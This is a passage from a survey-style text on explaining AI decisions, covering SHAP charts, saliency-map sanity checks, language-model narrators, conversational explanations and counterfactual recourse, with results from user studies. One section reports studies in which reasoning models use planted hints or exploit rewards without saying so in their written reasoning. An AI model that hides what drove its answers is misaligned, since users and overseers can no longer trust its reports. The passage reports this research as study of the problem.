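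The proof leaves the designer to choose what replaces an "absent" input and which case to compare the applicant with, and both choices affect the chart. Common shortcuts for replacing inputs treat them as independent, so the model may have to score combinations that rarely occur, such as a tiny income with an enormous debt. The comparison case matters too. When contributions are measured from zero, income helps the applicant and debt hurts most. When they are measured from the average applicant, income counts against the applicant and missed payments hurt most. Both results are correct, because the comparison case serves as Miller's foil, and readers have to guess that case if the chart doesn't label it.

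*InstaSHAP* (2025) recommends checking whether SHAP suits a problem by training an additive model, which sums a separate effect for each input, on the same data. SHAP values are generally trustworthy if this model matches the black box's accuracy, but the lender could then use the additive model instead, as Rudin would advise. If the additive model is less accurate, the black box probably depends on interactions that single bars can't represent. This accuracy gap is very large for images and language.

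### What the bar chart leaves out

The loan chart has three bars pointing left from the average score of 1.4, two of length 0.5 and one of 0.6, ending at −0.2. It is accurate but a poor guide to what the applicant should change. The bars account for the gap of 1.6 between this applicant and the average one, but the applicant is only 0.2 short of approval. Someone using the chart to decide what to change might try to reach the average on all three inputs, or start with the longest bar, which represents payments already missed. A small rise in income or a small cut in debt would be enough, but the chart doesn't show this because it leaves out the threshold and the weights.

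Readers tend to fill such gaps themselves. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this on 200 people in Britain, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The setting was a home health system that predicts the risk of a chronic disease. Each participant saw four types of explanation:

- a bar chart of how important each input is to the model overall
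- a "decision surface", which is a map of how the prediction changes as two inputs vary
- a counterfactual sentence
- the model itself, as an equation or a decision tree

The models were simple enough for every explanation to be perfectly faithful, so any errors came from how participants read the explanations. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to decide only one of them.

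When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, 85% of participants answered correctly with the decision surface, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. When it did not, participants did best with the counterfactual, but only 39% recognised that they could not infer the answer, and significantly fewer did so with each of the other three. Random guessing among the three options would be correct 33% of the time.

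The mistakes were understandable. After seeing the importance chart, participants had to judge whether raising a person's body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk. They couldn't tell from the chart, because it showed the size of each input's influence but not its direction. For the equation-based model, the researchers charted the size of each weight as a share of the total. A similar chart of the lender's formula would show missed payments at 80%, debt at 13% and income at 7%, but not that income helps and the others hurt. After seeing the decision surface, participants had to judge whether the two inputs on the map were the most influential, but the researchers had picked those inputs at random.

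People who misread the importance chart in this way were also more confident in their answers than those who recognised its limits. This is a problem for studies that rely on self-reported understanding, because the bar chart and the decision surface were also rated the easiest to understand. However, each type of explanation came in its usual format and with its own statements, so the differences may be partly due to the format or to how difficult the statements were. Some participants may also have avoided "cannot infer" because they assumed that a quiz question has an answer.

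Technical training does not reliably prevent these errors. Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues studied how data scientists use such tools in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) reports that they found data scientists tend to misuse tools like SHAP and rely on them too much. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) describes a survey, apparently from the same research, in which many data scientists over-trusted explanations, especially those from widely used tools. The review adds that people who have spent a long time building a model may accept a chart because it matches what they already believed. These people often have to decide whether the model is fit for use.

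### Heatmaps over images

The inputs in a photograph are pixels, so a heatmap scores pixels or patches and shows the scores as colours instead of bar lengths. The simplest heatmap uses the gradient, which measures how much the network's score for a label such as "bird" would change if a pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, uses a late layer of the network, whose coarse grids each respond to some visual feature. It weights each grid by its influence on the label, adds the grids up, keeps the positive values and stretches the result over the photograph as a soft blob. Guided backpropagation gives a much sharper picture by discarding negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network.

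In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether sharp, convincing heatmaps depended on the model. They took trained image classifiers and replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, until every layer was random. A heatmap that explains the network should change drastically under this test. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps did, but guided backpropagation maps barely changed, even with every layer randomised. In maps from two other methods, which multiply the gradient by the image, the outline of the bird in the example image stayed visible, although the positive and negative scores had become unrelated to the original ones.

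In another test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a network could only memorise them. For a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant. The researchers noted that an edge detector, which uses no model or training data, produces very similar pictures. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) later confirmed that this is partly because multiplying by the input carries the image's own structure into the map, whatever the weights are.

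Later work made the test look less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when the image contained several objects and only one determined the label. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed that a map of pure noise does extremely well on the test because it never resembles its earlier version. They also argued that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are random, because a patch of grass can't affect the output if the intact lower layers don't respond to it. Their own test covered up parts of the image and recorded the effect on the output. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient on it.

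None of these critics disputes that a heatmap should depend on the model, and new methods still have problems meeting this requirement. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), randomising the last three layers of a network left the maps from one proposed method almost unchanged (a rank correlation of about 1.00), although some similarity is expected if Binder's argument is right. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) randomised a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, and found that some maps kept part of their structure even though the calculation behind them had changed almost completely. The randomisation test is best used to raise suspicion about a method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes passing it as necessary but not sufficient.

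The main alternative is a deletion test, which removes the most highlighted patches first and tracks how fast the model's confidence falls. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) found that the results can depend heavily on how the patches are removed. They tested heatmaps for a classifier of breast MRI scans. When they painted the patches black, Grad-CAM scored 0.347, where lower is better, barely ahead of the 0.355 for removing patches at random. When they instead blocked the patches inside the network's computation, the scores were 0.336 and 0.512. The difference probably arose because black squares are unlike anything in a real scan. In their example of a malignant case, every method designed to explain a particular diagnosis highlighted the tumour, yet the methods' deletion scores differed considerably. A radiologist who trusts a heatmap because it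 highlights the tumour therefore hasn't checked whether it shows what the model relied on. The classifier was right on only 57% of test cases, so the ranking of methods may not hold for better models, but the test will probably still be sensitive to how patches are removed.

### Interactive displays

Interactive displays can let people explore questions that a static picture leaves open. Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, tried this with 24 people and a bird identification task. They used three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, bar charts of concepts such as "wings", and image regions that resemble typical examples. Each came in a static version and three interactive ones. The first interactive version had a slider that hid or revealed parts by importance. The second had an overlay that named the bird part under the cursor, or marked on the photograph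 the part named in the bar chart. The third, a counterfactual version, let people edit the bird, for example by turning a red wing blue, and watch the prediction and explanation change.

Participants preferred the overlay to both the static picture and the counterfactual version, and rated it best for connecting highlighted pixels with parts of the bird. Half said the slider made the explanation less overwhelming. Half also found the counterfactual version overwhelming, perhaps because its six menus, with two options each, produce 64 possible birds. Still, 20 of the 24 participants found it useful for understanding how the model reasoned. In 61 of 72 trials, people made one edit at a time and undid it before making the next. Six participants used the counterfactual version to work out what the confusing concept chart meant, which suggests that interaction could help people learn to read the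 static display.

The study can't show that interaction improves understanding. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between versions, and the statistical comparisons cover ratings and rankings, not whether people read the explanations correctly. The explanations were mock-ups, participants had about two minutes with each, and all participants had an academic or research affiliation. Panigrahi and colleagues also warn that users might keep editing until the explanation agrees with what they already thought. They recommend allowing one edit at a time and making the default picture good enough for people who never use the controls. This would be harder to do in a live display of a robot's decisions, where the picture changes while the person is reading it.

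### People who cannot see the picture

Charts, heatmaps and interactive displays depend on the reader being able to see them. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 79 studies from 2019 to 2024 that tested explanations with users. SHAP appeared in 33 and LIME in 30, usually as charts. Only three of the papers discussed accessibility, mainly in terms of colour blindness, and only one reported participants with any visual impairment.

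The team then built a system that predicts road traffic and explains its predictions with LIME and SHAP, each in a simplified and a detailed form. On the advice of six accessibility experts, they added a written description to every chart. They also made the detailed SHAP chart navigable by keyboard, with a sound for each data point. Ten people with sight loss signed up to try the system, but only three actively participated, two of them blind and one with low vision.

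One description gave the predicted flow as 5,558.40 vehicles per hour, with an importance score of 1,778.71 for road occupancy and 1,336.19 for speed. Listeners have to remember and compare two long numbers to learn what sighted users would see at a glance, that one bar is about a third longer. One participant found the detailed SHAP explanation hard to understand even with its description, and another said the information was readable but its significance was often unclear. All three participants said the simplified versions gave them a better overall understanding. They preferred paragraphs or short points to complex charts, though they wanted the detailed LIME version for close inspection.

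Peixoto and colleagues stress that three people can't represent everyone with sight loss, but some of the participants' difficulties were specific enough for a designer to act on. For example, tables were hard to follow even when the screen reader announced the row headers, because listeners still had to picture the grid.

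## Textual explanations, from templates to language models

Most readers have a milder form of the trouble that the participants with sight loss had with long numbers, because text presents one thing after another. Presenting facts in sequence works well for explaining order, cause and context. For example, "Your debt was already high for your income, so two missed payments were enough to take you below the threshold" connects three facts about the refused applicant, which three bars can't do. The lender can add why it cares about missed payments, and the applicant can reply with another question. But text is bad at showing many quantities at once. Few people would find the largest of 30 contributions in a paragraph as quickly as the longest of 30 bars.

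*Going beyond Visualization* (Sevastjanova, Beck and colleagues, 2018) argued that designers should combine pictures and text. The simplest way is to present the same content in both. The paper cites an experiment by Michelle Borkin and colleagues in which such repetition helped people recall a chart's message. But a written account of every decision would overwhelm the user, so Sevastjanova's group preferred to use the picture for the overview and text for a single decision, the input data or the quality of the results. The text can stay hidden until the user asks for it. In one example, a chart shows a decision tree that sorts homes into New York and San Francisco, and pointing at a home brings up a sentence listing the conditions it met, such as an elevation above 34 feet. This is a position paper, so its examples are options for designers to test rather than findings.

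### Filling in a template

The simplest way to turn attribution scores into text is a template, a sentence with gaps that a program fills. Suppose the lender uses "We refused your application mainly because of [first reason], followed by [second reason]." The program drops any input that helped the applicant, sorts the rest by the size of their scores, from largest to smallest, and fills the gaps with stored phrases for the first two.

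The contributions, measured against the average applicant, were −0.6 for missed payments and −0.5 each for debt and income. The letter therefore lists missed payments first, but debt and income tie for second, and an arbitrary rule, perhaps alphabetical order, determines which one appears. If the program measures contributions from zero instead, the letter reads "mainly because of your debt, followed by your missed payments". An applicant who received both letters would think the lender had changed its mind. Starting the sentence in the first letter with "Compared with our average applicant" would at least show the reader which comparison was used.

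The word "mainly" is also a problem because it is fixed in the template, so the program prints it whether the top two contributions are 0.6 and 0.5 or 6 and 0.5. The designer could reserve it for cases where the first contribution is at least twice the second, but the remaining cases would then need another sentence, and more distinctions like this would soon require dozens. Templates still have an advantage for a lender that has to give legally adequate reasons, because it can read every sentence the program might produce before sending any of them.

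### Rules with a stated reach

"Because of your debt" gives the reader no idea what the model would do with anyone else. LIME's inventors tried to fix this in a later method. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, explain a decision with a rule whose conditions are all true of the case and which almost settles the model's decision, whatever the other inputs are. Two numbers describe a rule A:

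precision(A) = P( f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A )

coverage(A) = P( z satisfies A )

Here x is the real applicant, z is a randomly varied one, and f is the model's decision. Precision is how often the model makes the same decision for z as for x when the rule applies to z, and coverage is how often the rule applies to z. The method looks for the rule with the greatest coverage among those that reach a chosen precision, which was 95% in the paper.

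For the loan, one such rule is "income at most 40, debt at least 15 and two or more missed payments". No one who satisfies this rule can score higher than the refused applicant's −0.2, so it always leads to refusal and its precision is 100%. If six in 100 of the varied applicants satisfy it, its coverage is 6%. All three conditions are necessary for the guarantee. Without the debt condition, for instance, the rule would include a person with no debt, who could score 1.3.

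The computer can't test every possible rule, so it builds rules one condition at a time. It starts with an empty rule and tries adding each condition that is true of the applicant. For each candidate rule, it generates varied applicants who satisfy the rule, runs them through the model and counts how many get the same decision. It takes more samples where the leading candidates are hard to tell apart, keeps the best ten, and tries adding another condition to each. It returns the rule with the widest coverage among those that pass the precision test. The examples in the paper took from a few seconds to a few minutes.

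One revealing rule described how a system that answers questions about pictures handled a photograph of a dog. The rule's only condition for the answer "dog" was that the question contained the word "What", and the system gave that answer even to "What floor is featured in this picture?"

Ribeiro and colleagues then tested the rules on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students predicted a model's decisions on new cases, or answered "I don't know". After one explanation of a model that predicts people's income, students who saw a rule were right in 100% of their predictions, compared with 68% for those who saw LIME's weights. But students with the rule made a prediction in only 43% of cases, compared with 89% for those with the weights. Per 100 cases, that is roughly 43 right and none wrong with the rule, and 61 right and 28 wrong with the weights. The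 students with rules were also about twice as fast. Their advantage in precision was inconsistent. It disappeared on this model after a second explanation, and on a model that predicts rearrest it appeared only after the second. The rules did reliably make people decline to predict when they had no grounds for a prediction. This matters because few of the lay participants in Xuan's study recognised when they couldn't infer an answer.

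The method works worst for cases near the boundary between two decisions. In one example, the income model gave a man a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, and the rule needed nine of the 12 facts about him, which made it precise but applicable to almost nobody else. The refused applicant, only 0.2 short of approval, is also close to the boundary.

Readers can also mistake a rule's numbers for the model's thresholds. "Income at most 40" might suggest that 41 would be enough, but 40 is the applicant's own income, and they would need 44. In practice, the method has to divide continuous inputs such as income into ranges first, and the Alan Turing Institute warns that this can create arbitrary thresholds.

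### Language models as narrators

A language model can describe attribution scores more flexibly than a template can. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to a model that forecasts one French household's weekly electricity consumption. SHAP scored the model's nine inputs, most of which were consumption in earlier weeks. The researchers then gave a language model the forecast, the inputs, the forecasting model's usual error and the SHAP scores in order of size, and had it write at most six bullet points.

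A narrator of this kind can connect the scores and add context, but the context may not come from the model being explained. Given a score of −0.6 for missed payments, it might write that missed payments "suggest difficulty managing your finances". That reason is plausible, but the lender's formula contains only a weight, and the lender may never have considered it.

Researchers have mostly checked the quality of the text. *NEURON* (2026) reports that its clinical narratives covered 94% of the SHAP total and scored 0.79 for "sensemaking", against 0.27 for the raw scores. A narrative can mention every important input and still give the wrong reason why an input matters. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier systems. Explingo adds a second language model that grades each narrative for accuracy, completeness,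 fluency and conciseness. With XAIstories, general users found the narratives more convincing than the SHAP explanations alone in 93% of cases. They also understood the model's reasoning better, but their agreement with its decisions did not change.

Lukassen and colleagues tested whether good narratives help with a task. Judges estimated how far off a forecast was. They were correct 42% of the time when given the scores and error figures, and 39% when also given a narrative. In a second experiment, some judges received a narrative about a different week. They were about as accurate and confident as judges who received the right narrative, and slightly more confident than judges who received none. The presence of text seems to have mattered more than its content.

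Most worryingly, judges who had a narrative flagged only 15% of the forecasts made from falsified inputs as unreliable, compared with 30% for judges without one. The researchers had lowered the past consumption figures in cold seasons and raised them in warm ones, which made the forecasts unreliable. The SHAP scores still reflected how the model had used the false figures, and the narratives presented those scores in sensible prose.

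The only judges were the two language models that had written the narratives. The researchers suspect that fluent text would reassure people even more easily, but only a study with people can establish that.

### Asking follow-up questions

If explaining is as social as Miller holds, conversation should suit it well. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared conversational explanations with a dashboard in an experiment with 306 people. Participants judged ten loan applications. They first decided alone, then saw the AI's advice, which was right 70% of the time, and could change their decisions.

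A control group got only the advice. The other groups could all consult the same five kinds of explanation, including SHAP charts, the smallest change that would reverse the advice, and a tool for trying out different applicants. On the dashboard, people switched between explanations with tabs. In the rule-based chat, they picked questions from buttons and menus. In the third version, they typed freely, and a GPT-4 assistant chose an explanation method and wrote up its output.

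| Average per participant | Advice only | Dashboard | Rule-based chat | Language model chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision agreed with the advice | 74% | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| Kept a correct first decision when the advice was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |
| Final decision was correct | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Time taken | 22 min | 34 min | 52 min | 62 min |

All the explanations increased overreliance. People whose first answer was right accepted wrong advice much more often when they could explore reasons for it, and most often with the language model. Final accuracy did not differ significantly. Another version of the rule-based chat that steered people back to the inputs they had themselves considered important did no better.

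He and colleagues' summary says that conversation improved understanding, but their tests found no significant improvement over the dashboard. People who used the language model were worse than the other groups that received explanations at naming the inputs that mattered most to the AI. The researchers suggest an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which a fluent answer leads people to think they understand more than they do. Fatigue may have contributed, since the language model group spent almost three times as long on the task as the control group. The overreliance figures are based on only three of the ten applications, the ones the AI got wrong. The difference between the dashboard and the language model was significant, but the difference between the dashboard and the rule-based chat was not, so the experiment is stronger evidence against fluent assistants than against conversation.

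### A language model's account of its own answer

In the methods described so far, a separate calculation supplies the explanation's content, and a designer can check the text against it. There is no such calculation when a language model decides on the loan itself and then explains why. The model produces text piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of everything before it. If it writes "refused" first, the explanation is the kind of text that usually follows a refusal, and it can't have influenced the decision. Training can make explanations match the model's actual computation even less, because human raters reward explanations that satisfy them and can't see that computation.

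Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so the working can influence the answer. But they also process the prompt as they answer, and much of the computation behind each word never appears as text, so something in the prompt can change the answer without showing up in the working. When Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut such reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, the effect on the answer varied a lot from task to task.

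Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured this kind of omission in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one answer. The six types of hint included a remark that an expert favours the answer and data that looks like a leaked answer key. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably caused the switch, and a faithful account would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, the unfaithful accounts were longer than the faithful ones, so the hints weren't left out for lack of space. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

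Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 70% of those. The rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. Models acknowledged a hint least often (36%) when it was a claim that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation, and most often (79%) when it came from a stolen answer key.

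These figures look much better than Anthropic's, including for DeepSeek-R1, which was in both studies and scored 75% in Young's. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The definition clearly affects the rate. For hints that cited a professor, the rate was 97% when any mention of the professor counted, and 54% when the reasoning had to depend on the hint. A model might write "The professor favours C, but let me check" and then argue for C, and it is debatable whether that is a faithful account. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing models within one study than for measuring how honest a given model is.

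Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even without them. As one sign of this, a model gave the same answer to two contradictory questions and supported it with different arguments. Young also cites Baker and colleagues, who counter that reasoning text can help people monitor a model for dangerous behavior even if it doesn't match the model's computation perfectly.

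Ordinary users may see even less of what influenced an answer. A rough keyword search by Young found signs of the hint in about 88% of the reasoning texts but only 29% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young calls this gap suppression, although a model that just gives a short answer would produce the same pattern.

### How people read displayed reasoning

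*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether displayed reasoning helps people spot wrong answers. High school graduates, in five groups of 25, judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight difficult science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

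| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Full reasoning text | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text persuades people whether or not the answer is right, but in their results the full text raised acceptance of correct answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The results for the one-sided argument fit their conclusion better. The two-sided version did best on wrong answers, but each figure for wrong answers comes from only about 100 judgements, so a seven-point difference could easily be chance.

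Participants said that 83% of the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with only 57% of the full reasoning texts. Yet a different language model had written the arguments afterwards, so they couldn't be a record of how DeepSeek-R1 had reached its answers. Participants apparently judged how well each text explained the answer, since they had no way to check whether it described what the model had done.

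Marusich and colleagues had GPT-4o predict whether students would pass a course or whether people earned more than a certain amount, and then justify each prediction in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The 320 participants were no more accurate with any of these explanations than with the prediction alone. They followed the AI significantly more often when they saw the neutral explanation, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. The extremely persuasive explanations didn't increase reliance further, but they slowed people down.

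Giving people evidence to check an explanation against might help more than improving its text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues in which participants could open two passages of evidence beside the AI's verdict and explanation. Participants rated explanations as useful especially when the verdict was correct or the model was highly certain. Whether they saw a short justification or step-by-step reasoning made no significant difference. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links each claim in an AI's answer about research papers to its evidence. The 26 participants trusted the AI less with these links, but how much they relied on it did not change significantly.

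## Counterfactual explanations: what would have changed the decision

A counterfactual is easier to check than a fluent reason for a refusal because it makes a definite claim about the model. If the lender writes, "We would have approved the loan if your income had been 44", anyone with access to the model can enter 44 and check the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that organizations give people such statements about automated decisions whether or not the law requires it. People could use them to understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. Wachter and colleagues argued that none of these uses requires a company to reveal the internal workings of its model, which it usually wants to keep secret and most applicants couldn't follow.

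### Searching for the nearest approval

Finding a counterfactual for the loan formula takes only arithmetic. The refused applicant is 0.2 short of approval. An income of 44 instead of 40, or a debt of 13 instead of 15, would make up the difference exactly, and one fewer missed payment would more than make it up.

A neural network has no short formula to rearrange, so Wachter and colleagues search for the answer instead. They look for the altered applicant x′ that solves

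min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real applicant, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered one, and y′ is the output the applicant wants, in this case a score of zero. The first term penalizes missing that target. The second, d(x, x′), is the distance between the two applicants, so it penalizes changing more than necessary. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms. The program finds the best x′ for one value of λ, raises λ, and repeats until the output is close enough to the target. This is much like training a network, except that the search adjusts the data instead of the weights.

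Suppose only income can change and 10 of income counts as one unit of distance. With λ at 5 or below, the best answer is to change nothing. At λ = 10 it is an income of 42, which scores −0.1, and at λ = 100 it is 43.8, which scores −0.01. As λ grows, the answer approaches 44 but never reaches it. An applicant who raised their income to 43.8 on this advice would get a second refusal, so the lender should run the final answer through the model before sending it. Researchers call a counterfactual "valid" if it changes the model's decision.

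The search can also settle on an answer that is better than those close to it but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore run the search from several random starting points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

### What counts as near

The simplest distance measure adds up the changes in whatever units the data use. If the lender records money in thousands, the nearest approved application is the one with one fewer missed payment, but recording money in tens of thousands makes the one with the smaller debt nearest.

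To avoid this, Wachter and colleagues divide each change by a measure of how much that input varies between people:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k. To compute it, one finds the median of that input across all applicants, then each applicant's distance from that median, and then the median of those distances. A few extreme values, such as millionaires' incomes, hardly affect it. Suppose it is 10 for income, 4 for debt and 1 for missed payments.

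| Change | Distance, money in thousands | Distance, money in tens of thousands | Distance divided by MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 40 → 44 | 4 | 0.4 | **0.4** |
| Debt 15 → 13 | 2 | **0.2** | 0.5 |
| Missed payments 2 → 1 | **1** | 1 | 1 |

The nearest change is different in each column, although the applicant and the model are the same. Dividing by the MAD removes the dependence on units but makes the answer depend on who else applied. If incomes varied half as much, the income change would count as 0.8 and the debt change would be nearest again.

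Adding up absolute changes, as this formula does, tends to concentrate the change in one or two inputs. Squaring the changes before adding them spreads the change across more inputs. With money in thousands and missed payments held fixed, the nearest approved application would then have an income of 40.8 and a debt of 13.4, which is harder to explain in a letter.

Wachter and colleagues show that a poor choice of distance can produce an impossible counterfactual. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and score on the LSAT, the admission test. They then computed the changes that would have given each student an average prediction. One student, whose prediction was above average, had a grade average of 3.7 and a test score of 48. With plain squared distances, the counterfactual was a grade average of −1.6 and a test score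 of 45.9. This formula gives a one-point change in grade average the same weight as a one-point change in test score, although grade averages cover a much smaller range. With the MAD formula, the student's grade average stayed the same and the test score fell to 32.4.

The first searches also produced fractional and even negative values for race, which was coded as 0 or 1 in the data. To fix this, the researchers ran the search once with each permitted value and kept the nearer result. Missed payments need similar treatment, because the smallest change in the MAD column above would be to 1.67 missed payments, at a distance of 0.33.

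For the two black students in the example, the final counterfactual changed their race to white as well as raising their test score. This is evidence that the network's predictions for them depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race out doesn't show that the model ignores it because, as Wachter and colleagues warn, a counterfactual describes only some of the things a decision depends on. Similarly, the letter about missed payments didn't show that the lender ignored postcodes.

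### Plausible changes and possible ones

A counterfactual is "plausible" if the altered case resembles real cases. It is no use as an example if it describes an applicant who couldn't exist. For instance, someone with a debt of 15 who was 2.0 short of approval would need a debt of −5. Limiting each input to the range found in the data prevents this, but it still allows odd combinations, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job. Photographs are an extreme case, because the same kind of search, run on an image classifier, can find a barely visible change that gives the picture an entirely different label. Wachter and colleagues suggest that such images lie slightly outside the space of real ones.

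A plausible change may still be impossible for the person. Many applicants have only one missed payment, but this applicant can't go back and make a payment they missed last year. The missed-payment counterfactual is therefore useless as advice about the next application, but it could still be the best one for contesting the refusal. If the records are wrong and the applicant missed only one payment, it shows that correcting the error would reverse the decision.

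Wachter and colleagues partly rely on this use to defend a simplification in their method, which changes each input as if the others would stay the same. That makes sense for errors in a record, since one entry can be wrong without another being wrong, but less sense for advice. Raising one's income may require a new job, and a lender that rewards years with the same employer might then lower the score.

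Systems that give advice therefore need to identify which changes are "actionable", meaning that the user can make them. *From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) describes a program that does this when explaining the behavior of homes and offices run by if-then rules. It distinguishes changes that the user can make directly, changes that can come about only through another rule, and changes that nobody can make, such as changing the weather. In the paper's example, Alice enters the living room, wants it dark, and finds the lamp on. The rules turn the lamp on after 5 p.m. or once the sun has set, and off when it is sunny or the room is empty. The program rules out changing the time or the sun, which nobody can do, and produces the sentence "The lamp would have been off if the room had been empty." Alice can leave, but that won't let her sit in the dark, and the program has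 no record of why she wants the lamp off.

A decision often has several valid counterfactual explanations. The refused applicant could raise their income to 44, cut their debt to 13, or combine an income of 42 with a debt of 14. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering a varied set, because a single counterfactual may be correct but name something the applicant can't change, even when changing something else would work. The lender still decides which ones to send, and it has an interest in choosing those that don't embarrass it.

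### Ranges instead of single values

An applicant who learns only that an income of 44 would have been enough can't tell how far the inputs could vary from there without losing approval. Some newer methods therefore give a region, which is a range for each input within which the model always approves. For this applicant, one region is an income of at least 42 with a debt of at most 14. The worst case in it scores 2.1 − 1.4 − 1.2 + 0.5 = 0, so the lender approves throughout. But the lender would also approve an income of 44 with a debt of 15, which is outside the region. A reader who took the ranges as requirements would try to change both income and debt when raising income alone was enough.

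VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (2024), compared regions with points in an experiment with 252 people who played refused loan applicants. Each participant saw one type of counterfactual in one format, which was a table, a sentence or a set of number lines. There were twelve questions of three kinds:

- which of two proposed changes, if either, would be most likely to get the loan approved
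- whether the model would approve a new application
- which value on an approved application, if it changed slightly, would be most likely to cause a refusal

People who saw regions got an average of 9.24 questions right, compared with 5.46 for people who saw points. Random guessing would have scored a little over 4, assuming that any answer on the correct side of the scale counted for the second kind of question. The format made no significant difference to understanding, but people took about six minutes to answer the questions with number lines and eight with sentences.

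Much of this gap comes from how the researchers wrote the questions. For the third kind, they took an application inside the approved region and moved one value close to the end of its range. Participants with the region on the screen could look up the answer, while those with a point couldn't tell where the range ended. The result shows that lay people can read ranges and that points leave out something applicants need. It is weaker evidence on whether regions give people a better mental model, since every question came with its explanation attached. Every group also got an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much points help compared with no explanation.

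In their comments, 45 of the 125 participants who saw points described judging an application by how close it was to the suggested values. This can easily mislead. For example, in the loan case, an income of 43 is very close to the suggested 44 but leads to a refusal, while an income of 60 is far from it but leads to approval. Of the 127 participants who saw regions, 59 described checking whether the values fell within the ranges.

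More than a quarter of participants said they were confused about why the model had those criteria. Some of the counterfactuals were instructions to earn less or borrow more, and a few participants suspected that the lender was predatory. The explanations accurately described the model, a random forest (a large set of decision trees) trained on a public loan dataset. But a counterfactual shows only where the decision boundary is, so people who find the boundary strange need a separate explanation for it.

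Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, added the missing comparison group, which received no explanation. They asked 236 online workers to estimate Dutch house prices with an AI's help. Each person received SHAP feature importance scores, point counterfactuals, interval counterfactuals (the same idea as regions) or no explanation. The counterfactuals described how a house would have to differ for the AI to value it at 50,000 less. In the first 20 trials, participants saw the house's details, the AI's prediction and any explanation, and then estimated the true price.

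| Explanation | Price error compared with no explanation (standardised) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Interval counterfactuals | −0.164 | below 0.05 |
| Point counterfactuals | −0.123 | 0.079 |
| Feature importance | −0.097 | 0.163 |

Only interval-based explanations did significantly better than no explanation. Röber and colleagues write that their results "firmly establish the superiority of interval-based explanations", but they also report that the explanation types did not differ significantly from one another. Point-based explanations brought three quarters of the improvement that interval-based ones did. The result for intervals fell just inside the usual cut-off for significance and the result for points just outside it, which is not evidence that intervals are better than points.

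The paper also treats a smaller price error as a sign of understanding the model. The next 20 trials tested understanding more directly by having participants predict the AI's valuation without seeing it, and none of the explanations made a significant difference. In the last 30 trials, people chose whether to submit their own estimate or let the AI decide. Those who had received intervals chose the AI more often than the group without explanations when they could see all ten facts about the house, but not when the researchers hid three of them. People generally made larger errors when they relied on themselves, so choosing the AI was probably sensible in this task. But the researchers did not vary the AI's accuracy, so it isn't clear whether intervals would also lead people to rely on an inaccurate AI.

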